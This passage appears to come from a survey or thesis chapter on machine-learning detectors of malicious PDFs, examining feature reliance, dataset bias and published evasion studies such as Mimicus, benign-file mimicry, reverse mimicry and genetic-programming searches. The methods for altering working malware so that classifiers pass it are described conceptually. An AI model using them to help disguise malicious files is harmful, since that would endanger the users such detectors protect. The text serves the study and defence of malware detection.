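The name of the vulnerable function was in the large file's raw bytes, where a simple text search could find it, while the small file hid the same name under several layers of obfuscation. A detector that looked for the exploit itself would therefore have recognised the large file more easily. PDFrate has no feature for this function, so its trees could classify each file only by its other properties, and the large file's were partly those of a normal document.

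If an operator set a strict threshold of 85 percent of the votes, PDFrate would flag the small file and miss the large one, although both would give the attacker control through the same flaw.

The two files differ in too many ways to tell which property changed the votes. The large file also had distinctive properties, such as identical document identifiers and streams with false compression labels, which may explain why most trees still classified it as malicious.

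### Important features that the forest could do without

A high rank doesn't mean that a model needs the feature. To test this, Smutz and Stavrou removed PDFrate's six most important features one at a time and measured the error in cross-validation on the Contagio files:

| Features removed | Classification error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14% |
| count_font | 0.21% |
| also count_javascript | 0.28% |
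| also count_stream_diff | 0.28% |
| also count_js | 0.29% |
| also pos_box_max | 0.29% |
| also image_totalpx | 0.29% |

The error doubled, but that is only about 15 more mistakes per 10,000 files. The error of the smaller version of PDFrate in the technical report rose by almost the same amount, from 0.13 to 0.32 percent.

The ranking shuffles a feature's values after training, which gives wrong values to trees that already use it, whereas the removal test drops the feature before training, so the algorithm can build different trees that use other features with similar information. A file without fonts often also has few objects, no images and no title, so the forest has many substitutes for count_font.

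By the fourth removal, both script counts were gone, yet the forest still classified more than 99.7 percent of the files correctly. Some related features remained, such as the number of automatic actions, but the test suggests that PDFrate could separate Contagio's malicious and benign files mostly by incidental properties.

This redundancy helps if a feature is unavailable, but it doesn't make the model less dependent on incidental properties, because most of the substitutes are incidental too. It also doesn't protect a forest that relies on the top features against files that deliberately imitate them, which a later section covers.

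### 1,842 files with one bag of paths

SL2013's poor performance during one week in October 2012 shows how a few paths could determine how it classified many files. That week, the number of malicious PDFs in the experiment rose from around 2,000 to around 5,000. Šrndić and Laskov found two large groups among them, of 1,842 and 2,595 files. The files in each group differed in their bytes but had exactly the same bag of paths. They concluded that most of the new files probably came from a single source that generated variants automatically.

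The smaller group had 99 paths, and the larger group had the same 99 plus 11 more. SL2013 missed every file in the smaller group and caught the larger group.

The linear SVM that Šrndić and Laskov used for interpretation made the same mistake, and its formula shows why. Each path is either present or absent, so the scores of the two groups differ only by the weights of the additional paths:

f(larger group) = f(smaller group) + w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₁.

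The smaller group scored just below zero, on the benign side. Eight of the 11 additional paths strongly indicated malicious files, and their weights moved the larger group's score well past the boundary.

The paper doesn't name the 11 paths, so some of them may have led to scripts or other parts of an attack. But if the files in the smaller group worked, they did so without those paths. The model had learned to recognise a particular way of building the files, and it narrowly missed those built in a simpler way.

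Counting files can also be misleading. All 1,842 files had the same feature vector, so a single wrong decision by SL2013 raised its miss rate for the week to 37 percent. Its 2,595 correct detections in the other group also amounted to one decision. A high detection rate can therefore depend on a few large families of files. In the following weeks, the training data included files with the smaller group's structure, and SL2013 classified such files correctly.

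### Training on one collection and testing on another

A model that relies on properties specific to one collection should do worse on files from another. Šrndić and Laskov tested this in 2014 with PDFrate's published features. They assembled a second collection the same size as Contagio's, with malicious files from VirusTotal and benign ones from Google, and trained an SVM on each collection.

The SVM trained on Contagio classified 98.5 percent of the second collection correctly, but the SVM trained on the second collection classified only 61 percent of Contagio correctly. Both collections had equal numbers of malicious and benign files, so random guessing would have scored 50 percent. The researchers later used 100 malicious Contagio files in their experiments, and the second SVM classified more than a quarter of these as benign even when they were unmodified.

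Šrndić and Laskov don't explain why the results were so uneven. The second collection's malicious files, which all came from 18 days of uploads, may have been too similar to one another. A model trained on them could classify them correctly using a few narrow rules that didn't apply to Contagio's older attacks. The 98.5 percent result is evidence that PDFrate's features didn't merely capture peculiarities of Contagio. But a researcher who tested in only one direction would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which direction they chose.

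Liu and colleagues found a different kind of failure in a more recent test, in which they trained three detectors on Contagio and tested them on about 45,000 newer files. Two were later designs that use Hidost's paths and are specially trained to resist evasion. The third, their own, uses a language model to represent objects and the references between them.

| Detector | Accuracy, Contagio | Accuracy, newer files | False positives, Contagio | False positives, newer files |
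|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on Hidost's paths | 99.15% | 85.15% | 1.9% | 25.3% |
| SVM on Hidost's paths | 97.58% | 92.04% | 5.0% | 12.6% |
| Language model trained only on Contagio | 99.90% | 94.40% | 0.1% | 8.6% |

All three still detected at least 97 percent of the malicious files. Most of the lost accuracy came from false alarms on benign files, which now included bills, books, test files and interactive forms. Contagio's benign files had evidently covered too narrow a range of ordinary documents for all three models. Liu and colleagues blame the special training of the first two detectors for putting too much weight on catching attacks, but that can't fully explain the false alarms, because the false positive rate of their own detector also rose from 0.1 to 8.6 percent.

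Differences between collections can reverse what a feature indicates. This happened in Kittilsen's data with mismatched stream and endstream markers, PDFrate's fourth most important feature.

### Bias in newer datasets

Researchers continued to use Contagio long after its attacks were out of date. *Evaluating Representativeness in PDF Malware Datasets* (Liu, Joyce, Matuszek and Nicholas, 2023) compared Contagio and a newer collection from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity (CIC) with malicious files from VirusTotal and benign files from Govdocs, a collection of government documents. Both datasets differed markedly from these samples. Liu and colleagues then built a broader dataset, PdfRep, and reported better results with it.

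A related thesis, *Building an Efficient PDF Malware Detection System*, illustrates how easy Contagio's malware is to detect. A method based on distance from known files detected 90.5 percent of it after training on only 20 benign PDFs. So few examples can provide little more than a rough model of a normal document, and most of Contagio's malicious files were far from it.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity tried to create a harder test with *CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022*, a dataset of 5,557 malicious and 4,468 benign records that tend to lack the typical features of their class. But in *An Ensemble Machine Learning Framework for Malicious PDF Detection*, Uddaula, Hasan and colleagues (2026) still reached 99.48 percent accuracy on it with a random forest and 19 simple features. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features as a linear SVM does, reached only 88 percent, so the dataset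 isn't trivial for every method.

Uddaula and colleagues also calculated how much each feature contributed to the forest's predictions. The two JavaScript counts contributed most, and metadata size and the startxref feature also contributed significantly. The researchers concluded that relevant security features, not dataset bias, explained the accuracy. But this kind of analysis can show only which features the model used, not whether they would work on files from elsewhere. The researchers call for tests on other datasets, such as Contagio.

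Work on other security data gives reason for caution. In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) tested 17 datasets, including CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022, with a deliberately primitive model that finds the best single cut-off for each feature and averages the resulting verdicts. This model got excellent results on most of the datasets, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the data. In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in eleven malware datasets, where a few features often dominated the classification.

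The newest PDF collections are larger or more current, but their malicious and benign files still come from different sources. *RIT PDFMal 2026* introduces a dataset on which a model based on decision trees scored more than 0.99 on F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms. According to *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* (2026), the dataset's malicious files came from VirusTotal between 2017 and 2025, while a web crawler collected the benign ones. A high score on this dataset could partly reflect the difference between the two sources.

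*PDFInspect* (2026) describes a much larger set of 262,113 files. The malicious ones came from malware repositories and the benign ones from sources such as government publications, academic papers and e-books. The paper reports removing duplicates by comparing file hashes (short fingerprints of a file's bytes) and checking the labels with several antivirus engines. It says this made the classifier learn signs of real threats instead of quirks of formatting, but neither step can ensure that. Correct labels don't remove differences between sources, and comparing hashes finds only exact copies. A hash comparison would have kept all 1,842 files from October 2012, because their bytes differed even though SL2013 couldn't tell them apart.

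## Which features an attacker can change

A model's reliance on incidental properties is a security problem only if the people who write malicious files can change those properties. They can set some features to almost any value, while others can only go up. Some values shift as a by-product of other edits, and a few features have to stay because the attack needs them. All three detectors have examples of each:

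| Control | PDFrate | SL2013 | PJScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely settable | Lower-case letters in the author's name, creation date | Presence of an optional entry such as /PageLayout | Presence of most 4-grams |
| Add-only | Number of /Font markers, file size | Paths in a finished attack, by the designers' assumption | 4-grams, if the original script has to stay as it is |
| By-product | Length of the author's name, relative position of a form marker | Names of the paths to a page that gains a shorter route from the Catalog | The value 1/√n that all 4-grams in a document share |
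| Required by a script-based attack | A /JS marker, unless compression hides it | Some path to the script | Some tokens, if the extractor finds the script |

A feature can be add-only for an attacker who alters a finished attack but not for one who writes a new file. Someone writing a new file can choose how many fonts it has. In a finished attack, adding /Font markers carries little risk, but removing one means changing a part of the file that the exploit may need. The experiments described here start from finished attacks. A later section covers features that must survive any change that leaves the attack working.

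### Counting PDFrate's controllable features

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov built Mimicus, a program that alters malicious PDFs to change the values PDFrate measures. They first had to reproduce those measurements, so they wrote search patterns for the 135 features with published descriptions and refined them until the results were consistent with those on PDFrate's website for a set of test files. This took time and expertise, but they considered it a small obstacle for a motivated attacker.

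Mimicus can change about half of the features it can measure:

| Features | Number |
|---|---|
| Settable both up and down | 35 |
| Add-only | 33 |
| Described, but not directly changed by Mimicus | 67 |
| Undisclosed | 67 |
| Total | 202 |

The paper's appendix lists all 68 features that Mimicus can change. One passage in the main text swaps the two counts and gives 35 as the number of add-only features, but the description of the program matches the appendix.

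The next table sorts the 135 described features into the eleven groups from the section on PDFrate:

| Group | Both ways | Add-only | Not directly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword counts | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Character counts in metadata fields | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Character counts in document identifiers | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Dates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Object and stream lengths | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Relative positions | 0 | 0 | 15 |
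| Page boxes | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Images | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Ratios | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Mismatches | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Whole file | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the freely settable features come from metadata. Thirty are counts of letters, digits, dots and other characters in the six text fields. Four are dates and time zones, and the last is the version number in the header. These values don't have to be true. In one published example, Mimicus added a creation date to a malicious file that had no dates, setting it to late 1993, the year Adobe created the format.

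The add-only features are the file size and 32 counts of keywords, page sizes and images. Raising a count doesn't always help an attacker. Seven of the 32 count disguised names, so a higher value would normally make a file look more suspicious. The same is probably true of the counts of /JS and /JavaScript, which an attacker would rather lower.

Some of the 67 features that Mimicus doesn't change directly are determined by features it can change. The length of the title, for example, is the sum of the title's character counts. Others seem to be left out for practical reasons. The document identifiers are strings, like the author's name, and exploits normally don't use them.

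Mimicus has less control over the features that matter most to the model. In Šrndić and Laskov's own version of PDFrate, it can change only five of the ten most important features: the counts of /Font, /JS, /JavaScript, obj and endobj. It can only increase these counts. The other five features are three relative positions, the length of the shortest stream and the length of the producer's name. In practice, Mimicus can also control the length of the producer's name, because it can set each of the character counts that add up to that length.

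### Why 68 isn't an upper limit

Šrndić and Laskov wanted any PDF parser to treat an altered file exactly like the original. The 100 malicious files they used exploited various flaws, and changing a file's objects could have broken its exploit in ways that were hard to predict. Mimicus therefore leaves the existing objects alone. The researchers checked that Adobe Reader and another PDF reader, Evince, behaved as before. They also submitted every file to Wepawet before and after the changes, and found that all the exploits still worked.

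The figure of 68 is therefore the number of features that one program could change without touching the document. Changing more would have required delicate edits to the file's structure, which meant more work and a greater risk of breaking the attack. An attacker who understands a single exploit well can be less cautious than researchers who need one method that works on 100 different files.

Šrndić and Laskov acknowledged that the altered files also had signs that were easy to recognise for anyone who knew what to look for, so a defender could have added a check for them. But the two researchers believed that a program could edit the existing contents directly without leaving those signs, and Šrndić reports in the dissertation that a later method did this.

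### What the extractor sees and what a PDF reader uses

Mimicus can change so many features without altering the document because PDFrate searches every byte of a file, while a PDF reader loads only the objects it needs. A file can therefore contain text that matches PDFrate's patterns but that the PDF reader never uses, so PDFrate's feature vector may not accurately describe the document the user sees.

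Šrndić and Laskov call this a semantic gap and cite Jana and Shmatikov, who had earlier found such gaps in how malware detectors process many file formats.

Smutz and Stavrou accepted some extraction errors because PDFrate makes them consistently. This argument is reasonable when the errors come from the way editing software writes PDFs, since a classifier can learn those patterns. It is weaker when an attacker chooses the errors, because consistent extraction also lets the attacker predict what PDFrate will measure.

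An attacker can raise PDFrate's page count without adding any pages that a PDF reader would show, by adding text that matches the pattern for a page. A different learning algorithm wouldn't prevent this, because it results from extracting features from the file's raw bytes.

### Adding and removing structural paths

SL2013 parses a file before computing its features. A parser finds the same objects in a file altered by Mimicus as in the original, so both should have the same bag of paths. To change SL2013's features, an attacker normally has to change the objects themselves.

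In their 2013 paper on SL2013, Šrndić and Laskov assumed that an attacker could add structure to a malicious file but couldn't remove the parts that made it detectable. They reasoned that adding harmless content is much easier than rearranging a document so that it still opens and triggers the exploit. Under this assumption, an attacker can add paths to a finished attack but can't remove any already there. They wrote that they couldn't verify whether attackers could overcome this limitation.

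Šrndić and Laskov also noted that some paths are hard to add because PDF readers strictly enforce parts of the structure. The binary encoding restricts an attacker a little further. If SL2013 counted how often each path occurs, an attacker could raise a single feature as far as necessary by repeating the same content. With binary features, a second copy has no effect, so the attacker has to add several different paths. Šrndić and Laskov considered this only a minor practical constraint.

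The assumption that an attacker can't remove anything is the weaker part of the argument. Some of the paths that SL2013 associated with malicious files are optional, such as /OpenAction/Type. Others can disappear from the feature vector without the file losing any content, if a font or other resource has a name that isn't on SL2013's list. Hidost's merging rules partly prevent this.

Later work also contradicts the assumption. Šrndić describes a method by Weilin Xu and colleagues (not the Xu group that built the keyword filter) that inserts, deletes and replaces objects in malicious PDFs. The method produced files that still worked as malware, so attackers can sometimes remove structure without breaking the attack. Šrndić cautions that the 500 starting files exploited only two flaws in one version of Adobe's reader. Other exploits may depend more on the structure around them.

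Parsing reduces the differences between how the extractor and the PDF reader interpret a file, but doesn't eliminate them. Šrndić reports that Carmony and colleagues found that Poppler, the parser that SL2013 and PJScan use, couldn't open files with some newer forms of encryption, even when the password was empty.

### Same tokens, different tokens or no tokens

PJScan's tokens stay the same when an attacker changes the names, strings and numbers in a script, and Šrndić argues that code disguised this way still stands out to PJScan. PJScan's designers tried extra tokens that would have made it slightly more sensitive to these changes. For example, a string lengthened from 50 to 500 characters would have had a different token.

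Changes to the way the code is put together do alter the tokens. The toy file's script, alert('Hello!'), has one 4-gram, NAME ( STR ). If its author wrote the greeting as two strings joined by a plus sign, the script would show the same message but have three 4-grams:

- NAME ( STR +
- ( STR + STR
- STR + STR )

The original 4-gram's value would fall from 1 to 0, and each new 4-gram would have the value 1/√3, or about 0.58. An attacker who can rewrite the code can therefore both add and remove token patterns, while one who has to keep the original script unchanged can only add them, by placing other scripts beside it.

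If PJScan's extractor doesn't find a script, that script's tokens don't affect the feature vector. If it finds another script in the file, the vector describes only that one. An attacker therefore controls what PJScan measures by choosing where to store the code.

Šrndić distinguishes extraction failures that better software could fix from those inherent in static analysis. An improved extractor could, for example, look for scripts in XFA forms and attached PDF files. But when a script retrieves code from ordinary text and runs it, a static extractor can only check hiding places that researchers already know about. There is no general way to recover such code without running the script.

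### When one change causes others

An attacker who can change 68 features can't necessarily give them any combination of values. Šrndić and Laskov themselves point out that the dependencies between PDFrate's features make them difficult to control. Their published example starts from the 2,726-byte malicious file described in the previous section. An algorithm chose target values that should look benign, and Mimicus then tried to produce a file with those values:

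| Feature | Original | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| author_lc (lower-case letters) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| author_uc (upper-case letters) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| author_num (digits) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| author_oth (other characters) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| author_len (all characters) | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| count_font | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| count_endobj | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| count_javascript | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| pos_acroform_min | 0.07043 | 0.07043 | 0.00716 |
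| size | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |

The target for author_len was 0, but the result was 11, because

2 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 11.

An author's name can't contain 11 characters and have a length of zero, so no file could have matched the target. The paper's main text describes author_len as directly modifiable, but the appendix doesn't list it among the features that Mimicus can change. The example is consistent with the appendix.

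The feature pos_acroform_min is the relative position of the first form marker. In the original file, the marker was about 192 bytes from the start, or 7 percent of the way through. It stayed at the same byte when the file became almost ten times as long, so its relative position fell to 0.7 percent, although nobody had set out to change this feature.

Other targets failed because they required lowering the count of /JavaScript markers, which wasn't possible, or giving the file a negative size. The algorithm had treated the features as independent numbers without checking whether a real file could have those values. Smutz and Stavrou had made a similar simplification when they tested PDFrate's resistance to manipulation. They changed the extracted numbers without creating files, and warned that the resulting values might be "inconsistent or illogical".

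Changing some features also changed others. In 100 altered files, Šrndić and Laskov found almost as many of these indirect changes as direct ones. With one of their two methods for choosing targets, 45 of the 68 controllable features changed in nearly every file. The other 23 rarely changed, most likely because matching the target required decreasing a feature that could only be increased or making some other impossible change.

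The features of the other two detectors also depend on one another. In SL2013, adding a font to a page creates several paths, because the font's dictionary has its own entries. In PJScan, each 4-gram shares three tokens with the next, so changing one token in the middle of a script can alter four 4-grams. Šrndić and Laskov cite a proof by Fogla and Lee that exact evasion of such features is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. That result is of limited help to PJScan, because a malicious file can pass without matching an exact target if it is far enough from the centre of the known attacks.

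Dependencies between PDFrate's features limit how precisely an attacker can set them, but the attacker can often still move them in the intended direction. In the example, count_endobj rose from 11 to 465, about half of its target of 918. In a decision tree, 465 and 918 have the same effect unless a cut-off lies between them. Many of the dependencies are simple sums and ratios that an attacker who knows the feature definitions can take into account. Target values taken from a real benign file are at least consistent with one another, although the malicious file's own contents still affect the result.

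The undisclosed features are a greater obstacle to exact control. Some of them probably change whenever the file grows, and an attacker who doesn't know their definitions can't calculate by how much.

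## Why reliance on these features made the detectors easy to manipulate

The argument that these detectors were easy to manipulate has three premises:

1. A detector's score depends heavily on incidental features.
2. An attacker can change many of those features while the attack still works.
3. The changes an attacker can make are large enough to move the score across the decision threshold.

If all three are true, an attacker can turn a file that the detector flags into one that it passes. The feature rankings support the first premise and the work on controllable features supports the second, but neither shows whether the third is true. A forest with 202 features might still classify the file correctly from the features left unaltered, and an attacker who can only add to a file may not be able to add enough. Researchers tested the third premise by attacking the detectors, at first by changing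 only the extracted numbers and later with real files.

### How additions can outweigh an attack

The linear score f(x) = w · x − ρ shows what has to happen. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and that a model uses five paths with these invented weights:

| Path | Weight | Original file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| /OpenAction/JS | +1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| /OpenAction/S | +1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| /Metadata | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
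| /PageLayout | −0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| /Pages/Count | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The original file scores 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 2.0, so the model flags it. Adding the three paths lowers the score by 2.2, to −0.2, and the model no longer flags it, even though the script is still there and its two paths still contribute 2.5.

An attacker who can only add binary features succeeds if the negative weights of the missing paths they can add sum to more than the file's score, f(x), in absolute value. If the model counted each path's occurrences instead of recording only its presence, adding a path with a weight of −0.7 three times would be enough for any score below 2.1.

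A real model might give such paths much smaller weights, or the malicious files might start with much higher scores. Only experiments can show whether the available changes are enough.

### Imitating PDFrate's most important features

The designers of PDFrate ran an experiment of this kind themselves. Smutz and Stavrou assumed that an attacker knew the six most important features and their usual values in benign files. They replaced these six measurements in the malicious Contagio files with random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation as the benign values. They did this one feature at a time:

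| Features imitated | Classification error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14% |
| count_font | 12.26% |
| also count_javascript | 17.04% |
| also count_stream_diff | 20.01% |
| also count_js | 20.07% |
| also pos_box_max | 22.18% |
| also image_totalpx | 22.30% |

The benign files didn't change, so nearly all the new errors must be missed attacks. If the percentages refer to the whole collection, half of which was malicious, an error of 22.3 percent means the forest missed nearly 45 percent of the malicious files. Imitating count_font alone would have hidden about a quarter of the malicious files.

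This is consistent with the removal test, in which a forest retrained without the same six features did almost as well. An attacker faces a forest already trained with those features, so a misleading font count sends a file down the wrong branch of every tree that tests it. Redundant features therefore help mainly if the defender knows in advance which features to remove.

Smutz and Stavrou proposed a less drastic remedy. They gave the imitated values to a small share of the malicious training files, kept the label "malicious" and trained the forest again. Some of their results were:

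| Share of training data altered | Error on original files | Error on imitations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14% | 26.12% |
| 0.05% | 0.14% | 14.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 9.19% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 1.13% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| 100% | 2.06% | 0.12% |

(The first row should presumably match the 22.30 percent of the earlier test, but Smutz and Stavrou don't explain the difference.)

Altering 1 percent of the training data removed most of the errors while barely reducing ordinary accuracy. Once some malicious training files have a normal number of fonts, the font count separates the two classes less cleanly, and the algorithm relies more on other features. Smutz and Stavrou concluded that PDFrate could resist imitation even by an attacker who knew its features, algorithm and training data.

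Šrndić and Laskov repeated both experiments in 2014 and found problems with each. They first imitated the ten top features of their own version of PDFrate. Changing only the extracted numbers gave results much like those of Smutz and Stavrou, but when they produced actual PDF files with these values, the attack had little effect. Their program could change only five of the ten features, and each attempt caused unintended changes in others. These changes probably pushed the files towards the malicious class. (The paper has "benign", but that would have helped the attack.) The 22.3 percent error therefore overstates what this attack could achieve with real files.

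Training the forest on the designers' imitations made it resistant to those imitations, but not to a different attack that Šrndić and Laskov had developed, which imitates many features of one real benign file. The forest's accuracy on files from this attack fell below 10 percent, probably because the first set of samples had made it less dependent on six features, while the second attack changed dozens. Training on samples of the new attack restored resistance to that attack. The remedy therefore works when the defender anticipates the right attack, which Šrndić and Laskov considered unrealistic in practice.

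### Did a nonlinear model protect SL2013?

Šrndić and Laskov also tested their own detector, SL2013. In their 2013 paper, they assumed that the attacker knew the whole model but could only add paths. They thought full knowledge was a reasonable assumption because an attacker could collect similar files and train a similar model, or extract the model from software installed on users' computers.

The decision tree was the easiest to evade. A file follows a single route through the tree, so one path added to the file can change its classification. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed this by adding one path to a real malicious PDF, which the tree then misclassified. They advised against using single decision trees for security. They expected a random forest to take more computation to evade but to have the same basic weakness.

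In practice, the linear SVM did fail in the way the invented example suggests. The same additions didn't work against the SVM with an RBF kernel, so the researchers devised a stronger test. They trained the model on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files and used another 5,000 of each for testing. They planned to find the benign file that the model classified most confidently and copy all its paths into the feature vectors of the 5,000 malicious test files.

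The number of missed attacks rose only from 28 to 30. (The two additional misses are 0.04 percent of 5,000, although the paper gives 0.025 percent.) In the same test, the linear SVM's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is what a detector would score on a balanced test set if it labeled every file benign.

Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation for this robustness. They suggested that the kernel's nonlinear transformation separated the paths an attacker could control from the features the model used. They also hypothesized that, more generally, models that are easy to interpret are easy to evade.

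The result was wrong because of a mistake in the program, which came to light when Šrndić later tried to reproduce it. The program had copied the paths of the most benign-looking *malicious* file instead of the most benign-looking benign one, so the altered files took on the features of another attack and the model still classified them as malicious. With the mistake corrected, accuracy fell to 50 percent for the RBF kernel as well. Šrndić published the correction in the 2017 dissertation and added that other researchers would probably have found the mistake soon if the program had been public.

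The kernel's formula makes the corrected result unsurprising. Suppose that a malicious file has 99 of the selected paths and that a benign file has 400 paths the malicious one lacks. After copying, the altered file differs from the benign file by at most 99 paths and from its own original by 400. With the designers' γ of 0.0025, the similarities are

k(altered, benign) ≥ exp(−0.0025 · 99) ≈ 0.78

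k(altered, original) = exp(−0.0025 · 400) ≈ 0.37.

The model's score combines many such comparisons, so these two numbers don't determine the verdict. But they show that copying a large benign file into an attack can make the attack more similar to that file than to its original version. The effect of adding one path can be harder to work out with a nonlinear model, but an attacker who copies everything doesn't need to know it.

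The corrected experiment changed only feature vectors. Nobody built the 5,000 corresponding files, and some of the paths might have been hard to add to a working attack. Šrndić calls the experiment the worst case for SL2013. It refutes the claim that the RBF kernel protected the detector, but it doesn't show how many working attacks would have evaded detection.

### Attacks on the running PDFrate service

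The 2014 study by Šrndić and Laskov did use working attacks. They took 100 malicious files from Contagio, altered them with Mimicus and submitted them to PDFrate's public website. The model had been trained on Contagio, so these files should have been especially easy to recognise. Before the changes, the model's votes were unanimous that 97 of the files were malicious.

Mimicus could change only 68 of the 202 features. The study tested what an attacker would need to know besides the features, which were published and known to all the simulated attackers. Some also had PDFrate's training data, knew its learning algorithm, or both. Attackers without the training data used a separate collection of PDFs, and those who didn't know the algorithm used an SVM in place of PDFrate's random forest.

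The attackers chose their target values in one of two ways. The first was to imitate a real benign file. For each attack, they tried 30 benign files and kept the version that did best against their own classifier. The second was to follow the gradient of an SVM, the direction in which its score changes fastest, while also favouring values common among benign files. This method always used the substitute SVM because it can't be applied directly to a random forest, whose score changes in jumps.

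Imitation lowered the median score to 42 percent for an attacker who knew only the features, to 37 percent for one who also knew the algorithm, and to 28 percent for one who knew everything. The gradient method lowered it to 34 percent for an attacker who knew only the features and to 29 percent for one who also knew the training data. In every case except imitation with knowledge of the features alone, at least three-quarters of the altered files received less than half the votes and would have passed at PDFrate's default threshold.

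Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features mattered most. An attacker who knew only the features could lower the median score from nearly 100 percent to 34, and full knowledge lowered it by only six more points. However, every attacker in the study knew the features, so the experiment had no comparison with one who didn't. It directly shows that knowing the training data and the algorithm added little.

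The training data was more useful for predicting whether an attack would succeed. If the attacker trained a copy of the forest on PDFrate's own data, the copy gave the altered files a median score of 29 percent, and the real forest gave them 28 percent. With substitute data, the medians were 18 percent from the copy and 37 percent from the real forest. An attacker with PDFrate's training data could therefore test altered files without sending them to the detector.

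#### Would secrecy have helped?

The attacks succeeded even though PDFrate's designers had left 67 features undescribed. Šrndić and Laskov wrote in 2014 that hiding enough of the hand-picked features seemed to be the only way to protect them. PDFrate's website also revealed more than it needed to by showing the exact share of votes instead of a verdict.

But a detector's design may not stay secret. Šrndić later cited a study of Google Chrome's phishing filter by Liang and colleagues. They started without inside knowledge and recovered 85 percent of the filter's 2,130 scoring rules from the part that runs on users' computers. They then defeated the filter on 100 recent phishing pages by changing fewer than four features on average. A detector that runs only on a company's own server would be harder to examine, although an attacker could still guess many of its features from published research.

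#### Would a different threshold have helped?

Many altered files still received around a third of the votes, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged more benign files. For the most effective attack, the false positive rate reached about 7 percent on 1,051 benign files, apparently at the threshold needed to catch all the altered ones. At that rate, a mail gateway that handles 100,000 benign PDFs a day would raise about 7,000 false alarms daily.

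PDFrate's random forest partly resisted the attack. The gradient method moved every file far into the benign region of the substitute SVM, but some of the forest's trees still voted to classify the same files as malicious. Šrndić and Laskov could not design an optimal attack on the forest.

Smutz and Stavrou later used disagreement among the detector's trees to detect manipulation. As Šrndić describes their method, a file with less than 25 percent of the votes is benign, one with more than 75 percent is malicious, and anything in between is uncertain. When Smutz and Stavrou repeated the Mimicus attacks, only 7 percent succeeded for attackers who knew the features, whether or not they also knew the algorithm. The rate was 10 percent for attackers who knew the features and the training data, and 33 percent for those who knew all three. The detector labelled most of the other altered files uncertain.

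About 1.6 percent of benign files were also classed as uncertain, or 1,600 a day at the same gateway, and each would need a slower examination. Šrndić expects the share to be higher in practice, because the test split old and new files at random between training and evaluation, whereas a detector in use would also receive documents from new versions of PDF software. The method makes evasion much harder for an attacker with partial knowledge, but partly by leaving some files undecided until the slower examination.

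### Starting from a benign document

All these attacks began with a malicious file and made it look more ordinary. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) instead placed malicious content inside a benign document, a method they called reverse mimicry.

The attacker's starting point matters. Suppose a rich benign document scores −3.0 under the invented weights. Adding a script with the two paths from the earlier example raises the score by 2.5, to −0.5, so the document still passes. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the weights. Dependencies between features are also less of an obstacle, because nearly all the values already come from one real document.

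Maiorca and colleagues tested the technique with real samples against several PDF detectors and reported that it easily defeated detection based on a document's structure. Šrndić and Laskov describe it as effective against PDFrate in a small-scale experiment. Nobody had tested it on SL2013 by the time of Šrndić's dissertation.

The hidden content can be a Windows program, another PDF or a script, and these cases expose different weaknesses. To close gaps in what the detector examines, Šrndić suggested passing embedded programs to a scanner made for them and analysing embedded PDFs as separate documents. SL2013 would already record the paths of a script placed directly in the document, so detection would depend on whether those few paths could outweigh everything else in the file. Šrndić thought they might, because script-related paths are among the strongest signs of a malicious file.

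Smutz and Stavrou had already argued that benign content isn't enough to evade PDFrate. It detected some malicious files in their collections that contained a lot of such content, including the 4-megabyte attachment with a news text. But the makers of those files had no reason to choose content that would mislead PDFrate, which wasn't yet a public service. The examples therefore don't show that benign content would fail to hide an attack if the attacker selected the document with the detector in mind.

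### A search for variants that still worked

Mimicus did not change a document's existing objects, and the tests of SL2013 were based on the assumption that attackers could only add to a document. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) thought that such assumptions underestimated attackers. Their program inserted, deleted and replaced objects at random, taking new material from a few benign PDFs.

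The search used genetic programming, a method modelled on evolution, to produce a group of variants, keep the most promising ones and change them again. To choose them, the program used the detector's score and a sandbox test, which opened each file in an old version of Adobe Reader to check that it still contacted the same internet addresses as the original attack. The program therefore needed no list of the detector's features, although Xu and colleagues knew that both detectors examined the structure of the file. They also assumed that an attacker could get a score for as many variants as necessary and that the model wouldn't change during the search.

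The program targeted the copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built and the RBF version of SL2013, which Xu and colleagues call Hidost. It started from 500 malicious files that both detectors flagged and, for each detector, found working variants of all 500 that evaded it. The PDFrate search took about a week on one desktop computer and produced 16,985 successful variants. According to Šrndić, the SL2013 search took less than two days, or about five minutes per successful file.

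Some files needed hundreds of changes to evade PDFrate, but 155 of the 500 needed only a single operation that inserted a page from a benign document. In one published example, a few extra pages lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43. These additions increased the file's size and its numbers of pages, fonts and streams, and they also shifted the average lengths and relative positions of its objects. The dependencies between features had made it hard for Mimicus to hit exact targets, but they also meant that one simple change altered many features at once, which was enough to make the forest misclassify files.

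#### How far the SL2013 result can be trusted

The 500 starting files exploited only two flaws, but Xu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter to an attacker, who needs to preserve only one known attack and can build a test for it.

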